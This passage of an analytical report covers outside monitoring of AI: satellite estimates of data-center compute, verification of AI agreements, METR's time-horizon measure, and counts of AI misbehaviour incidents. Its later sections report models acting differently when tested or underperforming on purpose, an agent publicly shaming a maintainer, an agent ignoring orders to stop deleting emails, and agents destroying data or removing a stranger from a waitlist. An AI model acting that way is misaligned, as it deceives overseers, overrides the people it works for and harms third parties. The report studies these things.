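At most sites, the researchers do not know which chips the owner installed. They infer this from Epoch AI's separate estimates of which chips each company owns, and assume that a chip goes into use about three months after its sale. For example, they assume that a Google data center opened in early 2026 contains a mix of Google's two most recent chips at the time.

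### Errors and gaps

Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 105 MW, that gives a range of 75 to 147 MW. The estimates are accurate enough to tell a giant site from an average one, but not to rank two sites of similar size.

The worst known error was in the estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. An error that large is easy to notice, but a doubled estimate for an ordinary site might have looked plausible. Some buildings also show no cooling equipment at all. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of chips.

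Undiscovered data centers are a larger gap. Epoch AI estimates that on December 3, 2026 its database covered 46 percent of the AI compute in use worldwide, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that Epoch's chip sales figures come from financial reports and analysts' estimates. Much of the missing compute may be in sites below 100 MW, which attract less attention. The database is therefore much more useful for measuring known data centers than for ruling out secret ones.

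Forecasts are less reliable than measurements because they depend on plans that can change. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus site to pass one gigawatt of total power in May 2026. The site apparently fell well short, because in late November 2026 it was not among the five largest in the database, and the fifth had only 473 MW of IT power. The forecast for Colossus 2, a Memphis site owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), was closer. The researchers expected 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Epoch AI estimated 1.1 million in late November.

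It is also hard to tell from outside who uses a data center. AI companies rent much of their compute, and the contracts are often secret. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a competitor of SpaceXAI, as the user. Satellite images could not have shown this. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says only that the chips at a large site in Inner Mongolia, China, "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

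Researchers can instead estimate a developer's total compute from its own disclosures. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI's published figures imply that its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI is less certain about Anthropic's capacity. Even exact compute figures would not show how capable each developer's models are.

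### Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia

Permits make American data centers unusually easy to study. Epoch tested the method without permits by investigating Horinger, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Huawei had announced the project, so the researchers did not have to find it.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies mainly on satellite images, seven of them high-resolution. It dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and then follows each building separately. The first building was running by June 2025, judging by coloured fringes on some of its fans. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan shows these fringes. In March 2026, water vapour above the cooling towers suggested that this building was still in use. A second building had cooling towers by then but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it. In May the researchers saw cars parked outside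 and fringes on its fans, and concluded that it had opened. A third followed in August. For a fourth, they relied on a local government announcement that it had passed an important completion step in September, and allowed three more months for installing the servers.

In August 2026 the site had an estimated 170 MW of IT power and compute equal to 81,000 H100s. That is 7 percent of the compute at Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which also lists Ben Cottier's November 2026 report on the site.

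Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of that report, gives some of the checks. The four buildings with dense cooling have a combined capacity of 286 MW, between the estimates from the backup generators (230 MW) and the substation (304 MW). This makes the power figure fairly credible, but generators and substations don't show how many chips are inside. The researchers inferred about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B from estimates of Huawei's sales. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centers, put Huawei's 2025 output of 910Cs at 653,000, so Horinger would need about a sixth of that year's production.

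The estimate also depends on how full the buildings are. Epoch AI multiplies their capacity by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone. If Huawei had filled all its racks, the site would have 107,000 H100-equivalents of compute, about a third more than the estimate.

The type of chip matters even more. The table divides Epoch's compute estimates for four sites by their estimated IT power.

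| Site | Chips | H100-equivalents per 100 MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Nvidia | 124,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 79,000 |
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 56,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 48,000 |

An analyst who saw 170 MW at Horinger and wrongly assumed the same chips as in Abilene would estimate 210,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. This error would be much larger than the usual error in the power estimate. The table also supports Xataka's main conclusion that China lacks efficient chips more than electricity.

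Before these detailed studies, outside counts relied more on what companies disclosed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributed about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset to the United States and 15 percent to China. Such a count could understate China's share if Chinese companies disclose less, and satellite images can partly correct for that. It is unclear whether governments learn anything new from this work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total computing power and expresses the hope that the American government secretly has a credible estimate of its own.

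### Comparing images with companies' claims

The Federation of American Scientists, which tracked the Chinese silos, also published *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide that uses images to check companies' claims about their sites. Its author also worked on Epoch's database, so the two sources are not fully independent.

In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and said it would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. An image from the day before the announcement confirms that work had begun. On April 21, 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows that builders had not finished the foundations. The steel frame seems to have neared completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the original schedule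 was clearly unrealistic, and in April the company moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

The other case involves gas turbines at Colossus 1. In 2024 xAI could get permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from an aeroplane in the spring of 2025 showed 35. According to the guide, this was a clear violation. After residents complained, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. It received approval for 15 permanent ones in July, and a satellite image from October shows 12. In this case, a public finding did change a company's behavior. It probably helped that anyone could count the turbines and check them against a legal limit, and that people nearby had a strong reason to object.

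Satellite images seem to be more useful for estimating power consumption than Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz expected, at least for large sites with visible cooling equipment. The guide cites their argument from late 2024 that it is difficult to extract the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from such images. They were largely right about the chips, since Epoch still has to infer the type from sales and ownership.

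The Federation of American Scientists shares some of their caution. In its guide, it recommends satellite images for following construction at a known site, but considers them poorly suited to finding unknown sites or monitoring data centers once they are open. Thermal images may help with monitoring. HotSat-2, a thermal imaging satellite that succeeded the failed HotSat-1, went into orbit in March 2026 and has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. Cost is another obstacle, because a recent high-resolution image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

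### The data SemiAnalysis sells

SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images to track data centers, but it sells its model to companies, which use it for forecasting and business intelligence. The public sees only extracts. For example, SemiAnalysis introduces its figures for Huawei's chip production with "our data shows". An article by Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025) on the danger AI data centers pose to power grids is marked as paid content, though its free opening gives the power of a cluster of 24,000 H100s as 30 MW.

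Paying customers may get more data, and they give the firm a good reason to be accurate, because a client who loses money on a bad estimate can cancel. But outsiders cannot check unpublished figures. Epoch AI publishes its formulas, its images and its reasoning for individual buildings, so any cooling engineer could have pointed out the mistake at Fairwater. The free and paid research also overlap, since Epoch cites a public SemiAnalysis post as one source for its PUE assumptions.

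### DeepSeek's researchers

AI development also depends on skilled people, who leave a public record when they publish. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose reasoning ability surprised investors and challenged assumptions about America's lead. The Cipher Brief, an outlet that covers intelligence, wrote that it is hard to know how much American agencies knew about DeepSeek's capabilities beforehand.

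In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined the 223 people named on DeepSeek's five main papers. They found 211 of them in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, and could trace the past employers and universities of 201. Of these, 111 had been affiliated only with institutions in China. Another 49 had at some point been affiliated with an institution in the United States, 31 of them for just one year. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now train leading AI researchers without foreign help, and that export controls on chips cannot address this.

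They also dispute the popular story that DeepSeek's staff were inexperienced. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, not far below the median of 338 for the people behind o1, an OpenAI model from 2024.

Some of the data are odd, however. The current employers listed for the authors include Boston Children's Hospital and the American branch of a drug company. The study also lists Wenfeng Liang, the name of DeepSeek's founder, among researchers who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although profiles of him usually describe a career spent entirely in China. One likely explanation is that OpenAlex sometimes merges people who share a name. That would give some authors foreign affiliations they never had, so the share who never left China may be higher than the study found. The number with American experience would be too high, and the finding that so many of them stayed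 only one year would be especially doubtful, because a single misattributed paper could look like a one-year stay.

Errors could also go the other way, since someone who studied abroad without publishing there might appear never to have left China. The sample also includes people who were not researchers. One DeepSeek paper has 197 authors, of whom 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance.

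The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 covering seven papers and 356 authors. The main result barely changed. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5 percent, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. But affiliations were unknown for 85 authors, almost a quarter of the total, compared with a tenth in the first study. Even if every other record were correct, the true share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41 to 65 percent, depending on where those 85 had worked.

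Zegart and Johnston call DeepSeek an "early-warning indicator" of America's shrinking advantage in talent. They collected their data in February 2025, a month after R1's release, so their own study could not have warned anyone about the model. An outsider could have done most of the same work before then, because four of the five papers had appeared by the end of 2024. But few people had a reason to study DeepSeek's staff until its model became famous.

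## Why AI capabilities are harder to see than missiles or reactors

Outside analysts can count China's silos but cannot see into them. But a silo has only one purpose, and its size limits the missile it can hold. A data center can train a weak model, train a strong one, or run existing models for millions of users, and it looks much the same from above in each case.

### A silo, a reactor and a model

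| | Missile silo | Nuclear reactor | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have a distinctive physical signature? | Yes: a shaft, a heavy lid and often a regular layout | Yes: a large reactor building, cooling water and heat | No: only the data center is visible |
| Does its form reveal its function? | Yes, though not whether it holds a missile | Only partly, because civilian plants can also make material for bombs | No |
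| How fast can it change? | Construction takes months or years | Construction takes years, but conversion to military use can be faster | Further training can change it in days or weeks |
| Can its owner copy or move it unseen? | No | No | Yes, because it is a file |
| Must its owner test it in the open? | The missile needs flight tests, which other countries can track | No, but a running reactor gives off heat | No |

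Missile sites were once hard to distinguish from space-launch sites. By 1962 American intelligence had found the main Soviet space-launch facilities, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles. Two years later the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The talks failed because the United States wanted inspectors at both military and civilian sites and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, Soviet missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch centres. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that this change, more than better satellites, allowed Washington to stop demanding inspections in the arms talks of that decade.

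Civilian and military nuclear plants never became distinct. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. In 1967 an American official wrote that governments could often find nuclear facilities on their own, but that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection", which is also true of data centers today.

A model itself is even harder to observe. It consists mostly of weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, and any sign of their purpose to be hidden in the code.

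### What compute leaves out

Better algorithms and training data let a developer achieve more with the same chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model did much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although both took about the same compute to train, so someone who knew only the compute would have judged them equally capable.

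A developer can also train a model on the output of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities and took 3 percent as much compute to train. Distillation requires access to the stronger model's output but not another giant data center.

After pre-training, the main training run, developers do post-training, which can teach a model to follow instructions or reason through a problem. This can greatly improve a model without new construction. Epoch AI considers post-training the most serious omission from existing estimates of software progress, because developers publish too little about how much compute it takes.

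Capability also depends on how much computation the owner uses for each answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that using more improves results after training has ended. The owner can use the same chips to answer a million easy questions or to work for hours on a few hard ones. An analyst can't tell from the site's power consumption which of these the owner is doing.

A large training run may not have a single location, so someone who looks only for giant buildings could miss it. Faster connections and new training methods increasingly allow several data centers to act as one. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run.

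Outsiders may also be assessing a model that its developer has already surpassed. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. During such a gap, a company's employees can use the new model, including for research on its successor, while the public can test only older ones.

Finally, a model, unlike a missile, may behave differently when it detects a test. It might refuse a dangerous request in a test but comply in ordinary use, or underperform on a task where its full ability would alarm its developer. Developers have published cases in which a model's written reasoning mentioned that the task looked like a test. Developers face this problem too, so even full access to the model would not completely solve it.

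### Effective compute after one year

Researchers combine hardware and software progress in a measure called effective compute:

Effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

An efficiency gain of 3× means that a developer needs only a third as much compute as before to reach the same capability.

Suppose outside analysts estimate that a company used 100 units of compute to train a new model, but the true figure could be anywhere from 50 to 200. One study puts software efficiency gains at 3× a year, and another puts them at 16×. The table shows how much compute the company would have needed to get the same result with last year's software.

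| | Training compute | Efficiency gain | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest case | 50 | 3× | 150 |
| Highest case | 200 | 16× | 3,200 |

The highest case is about 21 times the lowest (3,200 ÷ 150). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about 5× a year, so the range equals almost two years of that growth. Better satellite images would narrow it, but even if analysts knew the compute exactly, uncertainty about efficiency would leave a 5.3-fold range (16 ÷ 3). If that uncertainty continued for a second year, the full range would grow to about 114-fold.

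The contrast between 3× and 16× comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours international limits on advanced AI. The lower figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered only the pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's own analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. Its median across several levels of capability is 16×, and its average, which depends on subjective weights, is about 60×. Using 60× as the upper estimate would widen the 21-fold range to 80-fold.

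Both figures could be right, because they cover different years and different parts of training. They also concern only one kind of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes between reductions in the compute needed to reach a given capability and increases in the capability a fixed amount of compute can produce. MIRI measures the first kind, catch-up progress, which helps predict how soon other developers could match today's best model but is less useful for estimating how far the leading company has advanced. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up progress but disputed how much higher the true figure is.

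The lower estimate also has a wide margin of error. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3× to 1.8× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that all put the rate at roughly 3× or 4× a year. But one appears to be Ho's study and another is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

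In the studies that Epoch AI compares, the estimates and their error bars run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. The author's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10×, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. MIRI's equivalent estimate is 20×, with a range of 2× to 200×. All three ranges are wider than the 21-fold range in the example.

There may also be no single yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the training run. For a very small run of 10¹⁶ calculations, a decade of progress might have brought a gain of only 20×. For a run of 10²³ calculations, the estimated gain exceeds 20,000×. Most of that larger gain came from two changes: the switch to the Transformer (the type of neural network behind today's chatbots) and a better balance between model size and the amount of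 data.

If this is right, visible compute is more informative than the headline rates suggest, because a small project could not get most of the benefit. But the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ calculations, so the result for 10²³ is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

### What outsiders can detect, and what needs access

Efficiency gains also shrink the data center a monitor has to find. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents. If efficiency improves by 3× a year, the requirement falls below 10,000 in just over two years. At 16× a year, that takes ten months.

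That threshold matters because satellite detection becomes much less reliable below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group. The computers at a site of that size need only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but the site usually has large cooling equipment. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units resemble those of a hospital or hotel. At 100, the whole facility fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

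The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test of a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. The program detected every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to establish where detection fails. The threshold is also measured in power, so the compute that can escape notice will grow as chips become more efficient.

Deliberate concealment makes detection even harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might be able to hide a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, or even 100,000, though hiding the larger number would be difficult. Chip sales roughly limit how much computing power could be hidden. Of 20.2 million AI chips in one count, researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave around a million unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips from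 the factory onwards to searching for secret data centers, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

Finding a data center is easier than learning what it does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how a country uses thousands of AI chips over several months. It treats satellite images and open sources only as less robust supplements. The table combines this assessment with Koopmanschap and Barten's.

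| Method | What it could show | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction and cooling equipment | None | Weak below about 10 megawatts |
| Electricity records | Large, steady power use | The power company's cooperation | Cryptocurrency mines and some factories look similar |
| Power sensors on the chips | Whether the declared work accounts for the power used | Inside the data center | Unsolved technical problems |
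| Network taps between chips | Whether the chips did only the declared work | Inside the data center | Needs new, secure devices |
| Security features in the chips | A record of what the chips did | The chips themselves | Older chips may need replacement |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites and false declarations | People who know | Staff may stay loyal or lie |

Outside monitors can use satellite images freely, and journalists can talk to whistleblowers. Electricity records are harder to obtain, and the other methods need the consent of whoever runs the data center. Even power data from inside the data center would have limits. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell from power use alone whether chips are training a model or running one, especially if a government were trying to hide the difference.

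They suggest a physical restriction instead. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because sending text takes little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Physical inspections could begin at once if governments agreed to them, while most of the more technical methods in both papers need years of further research.

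### When inspection exposes secrets

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because the monitoring needed to catch cheating may also help the other side win a war. On their account, Iraq had nothing to hide after the 1991 Gulf War but obstructed weapons inspectors because it feared that the United States would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

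Coe and Vaynman express the problem in a mathematical model. An agreement holds only if the likely punishment for cheating outweighs the likely gain. The chance that cheating comes to light in any period is

λ + τ(1 − λ)

where λ is the chance that the effort to build the weapon succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. If both are 10 percent, the chance of exposure is 19 percent. Inspections that raise τ to 90 percent would increase it to 91 percent.

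The formula assumes that everyone immediately learns of a successful effort, which is doubtful for AI because a developer could train a much better model and keep it secret. If success were as hard to notice as the attempt, the chance of exposure without inspections would be only τ, or 10 percent. Satellite images and other public evidence can raise τ without on-site inspections, but for AI they mostly reveal construction rather than what a model can do.

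Inspectors could also do more damage at an AI company than at a missile base, because they could steal a model by copying its weights but could not carry off a missile. Vaynman and Volpe add that AI has uses throughout the economy and the armed forces, so exposing its secrets would affect much more than one weapon. They place technologies that are widely used, and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, in a "dead zone" for arms control. Of the five they put there, including cyber weapons and drones, only biological weapons became the subject of a treaty, and that treaty has no provisions for verification. They expect AI to face the same obstacles.

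However, their prediction is an extrapolation. Their study excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, and they describe AI mainly as an enabling technology, so AI might not have qualified. Frontier AI is also less widespread than AI in general, because training it requires thousands of specialized chips. In that respect it resembles nuclear power, which governments did open to inspectors.

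Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe, and think verification is likely feasible if governments want it enough. Much of the disagreement is about whether engineers can build devices that confirm what chips are doing without revealing the model. Baker and colleagues describe such devices in detail, but nobody has yet shown that these devices would withstand an attack by a well-funded government.

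### Models that anyone can test

Outsiders can examine released AI models much more easily than missiles or nuclear weapons. Anyone with an account can ask a new chatbot a thousand questions of their choice on the day it comes out, and specialists such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, can set much harder tasks. Outsiders can't test a foreign missile themselves, and the government that owns it chooses when to test it and may disguise the results.

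Testing a released model also avoids much of the uncertainty about effective compute, because an analyst who can measure what the model does has less need to infer it from chips and efficiency gains. Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest that when a technology is in the dead zone, governments focus on how others behave rather than what they possess. They admit that this approach detects a violation only after the damage is done.

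A public test shows only the minimum a model can do. Someone with better instructions, more computation or additional software may get much more out of the same model. Companies may also block dangerous answers in the public version while employees use an unrestricted one. Researchers can learn more from models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's R1, because they can train these models further and repeat the same test years later.

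Developers also publish a lot about their work, partly to attract customers and staff. They describe new models in technical papers and report the models' scores on standard tests. Without these publications, Zegart and Johnston could not have studied DeepSeek's workforce, and Epoch AI would have had even less data on software progress. But companies choose what to publish, and many no longer disclose how much compute they used.

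## Outside testers, incident trackers and journalists watching AI

Testers can learn what a released AI model is able to do, and incident trackers can collect examples of what it does for its users. Neither can see inside the company that built it. The public usually learns what happens there from the company itself, its employees, its victims or journalists.

### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model's ability by its 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for a task that the model should complete half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't itself work for two hours, since it usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

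Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do them and averages the times of those who succeed, though for some tasks it has only estimates. The model then tries each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR fits a curve that relates the length of a task to the chance of success. With length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is:

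Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If the horizon is two hours and s is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance on a half-hour task and a 20 percent chance on an eight-hour task. A model's success rate can still vary a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

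The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) notes that horizons for tasks that require a model to look at a computer screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. The model is also compared with a person new to the job, such as a freelancer, rather than an employee who already knows the company's code.

The trend has attracted more attention than any single value. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend from o3's release in April 2025 would have given a horizon of about six and a half hours by May 2026. The strongest model on METR's chart that month had a horizon of 16 hours or more. The public trend was therefore a fair warning of the direction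 but understated the speed, although the paper had noted that growth might have accelerated since 2024.

### Why the measure stopped at 16 hours

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, which estimates how long tasks must be before a model fails half the time. METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This is mainly because it has too few long ones. METR (2026) had expanded its collection in January from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them took a person eight hours or more. When a model completes most of these, METR has to extrapolate beyond its longest tasks to estimate where the model would fail half the time.

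Suppose a model completes 80 percent of tasks that take about 12 hours. The formula gives a horizon of 48 hours if the steepness, s, is 1, but only 24 hours if s is 2. Results on shorter tasks give some idea of s, but they can't show whether it stays the same for tasks that nobody has tried.

Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. METR (2026) calculated in March that correcting for them might lower the best models' 50 percent horizons by around 30 percent, but could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60 percent. A model with a measured horizon of 12 hours could therefore have a corrected horizon anywhere from about 5 to 12 hours.

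Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to prepare. To time a 40-hour task, METR would have to pay several skilled people for a week each, and some of those people might fail the task. By early September it had added no newer model to the chart. METR also warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, because it lacks the staff to test every release. In May the chart had no values for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

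### Counting misbehaviour from posts on X

METR's tests do not show how often models ignore their users' instructions in ordinary work. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, tried to find out from posts on X. They looked for users who had shared screenshots of scheming or links to the conversations, and defined scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what a model's users or developers want.

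The researchers began with a search for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or a shocked reaction, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model then discarded clearly irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep doubtful ones. Next, Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Finally, to merge posts about the same event, the researchers grouped posts with similar wording, combined groups that involved the same product and action within 60 days, and checked 14 widely shared cases by hand.

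| Stage | Number remaining | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected, October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents after removal of duplicates | 698 | 78% |

The 183,420 "transcripts" in the paper's abstract are the posts that passed a deliberately lenient screen. The 698 incidents include both scheming and "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly disobeying an instruction, which the researchers counted because it might lead to something worse.

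A score of 5 means that the post has clear evidence and an ordinary error is a less likely explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (almost three-quarters) scored exactly 5, so a slightly stricter grader would have discarded them. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9.

The incident that scored 8 is also one of the best documented. An AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on its own) proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it, the agent published a blog post shaming him. Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the agent's owner released its instructions, which did not call for this behavior. Most of the other cases rest on one user's screenshot, which could be fake or leave out what the user had asked for.

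To check the scoring, the researchers compared nine models' grades for 52 posts with those of two people. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the two people scored 0.70 with each other, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 with their combined judgement. This is a good result, but the researchers chose those posts to include many clear examples, whereas real incidents were very rare among the posts Opus scored. If Opus wrongly gave a 5 or more to 0.2 percent of the 183,420 posts, that would be about 370 false positives, or 41 percent of the 895. A test of 52 posts is too small to detect an error rate that low.

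Some of the most harmful incidents may not involve scheming. In one, a coding agent destroyed a company's entire online system, including two and a half years of student submissions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that such agents may have misunderstood their instructions.

### Whether incidents, use or reporting grew

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed screening, a measure of how much people discussed scheming, rose 1.7-fold, and posts that mentioned AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold.

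The share of posts with good evidence rose from 0.21 percent to 0.60 percent. It should have stayed about the same if people had only begun to talk more about misbehaving AI. More discussion can therefore account for a factor of about 1.7 in the 4.9-fold increase in such posts, which leaves a factor of 2.9 to explain.

Growing use could explain all of the increase. Companies released several models designed for agents during those months, and OpenClaw, free software for running a personal agent, appeared in November 2025. An agent that edits files for hours has many more opportunities to misbehave than a chatbot that answers a question, and it leaves a record that its user can easily copy. If the use of agents grew fivefold, the rate of incidents per session did not change, but if use only doubled, the rate rose about 2.5-fold. Developers could work out the rate from their records, but nobody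 can from posts on X.

Users may also have become better at documenting what they saw, especially after the matplotlib case in February. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention most of these possibilities and don't claim that models became more inclined to scheme. Their statistical tests show that the increase wasn't due to chance, but they don't show what caused it. For someone whose files an agent has deleted, the cause matters less than the fact that such incidents are becoming more common.

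CLTR has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), gives 158 incidents for June and 306 for July, with 1,664 so far in 2026. Headlines in several countries focused on the near doubling, and the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) called the increase a record.

The longer series looks less dramatic. The original study found about 10 incidents a day in its final month. The Observatory found about 5 a day in June, and the rate returned to about 10 in July. If the total of 1,664 runs to the end of July, the first five months of the year averaged 240 incidents each, so June was unusually quiet. The Insider's *ИИ-модели все чаще выходят из-под контроля пользователей*, a Russian report, gives 338 incidents for July 9 to August 7, or about 11 a day. That would be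 a record, but only slightly above February and March. The figures therefore fit a rapid rise last winter, followed by fluctuation.

These counts also leave out most of the people who use AI. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), software developers posted most of this year's cases. One exception came from an Australian gym member, whose OpenClaw agent removed another person from the waiting list for a popular class to give its user the place. The person removed would probably never have known that an AI was responsible.

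### Databases built from news reports

Older trackers rely mainly on the press. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, added 148 incidents between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). They include 27 cases of fraud and impersonation, 25 of political influence and only 11 involving agents or cybersecurity. One of the 148 incidents involved the altered satellite image of the American radar in Qatar.

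Such a database records many harms that would never appear in a user's screenshot, such as a wrongful arrest in 2021 in which police allegedly relied on facial recognition. But it is a poor measure of how common those harms are, and Atherton warns readers not to treat clusters of incidents as measures of frequency. The new batch has a large group from Kosovo, for example, because he noticed reports of fake election videos there and then searched the local press for earlier ones.

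News-based databases are also slow. On February 23, 2026, an OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a Meta executive who works on AI safety, despite her orders to stop. The database added the case in the batch that began in May, more than two months later. The study of X appears to have included it by March 12. Several notable agent incidents from late July missed the cutoff for the August roundup, although readers could already find them in the database.

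Counting a database's entries can also mislead researchers. The OECD's monitor is built from news stories, so it recorded the Observatory's 300 or so incidents in July as a single entry because a single story covered them. A researcher counting entries would give the whole month's misbehaviour the same weight as one fake advertisement.

Severity is even harder to measure. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that uses language models to classify cases from the AI Incident Database. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the harm in ten incidents. Their agreement was only 0.31, compared with 0.70 for the CLTR reviewers on the same scale. Several language models did at least as well when compared with the experts' final, agreed ratings. Matching people who often disagree doesn't make the models' ratings accurate, though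 it does make automation look reasonable. A much larger test would be needed to support a reported trend towards more serious incidents.

### What only company logs can show

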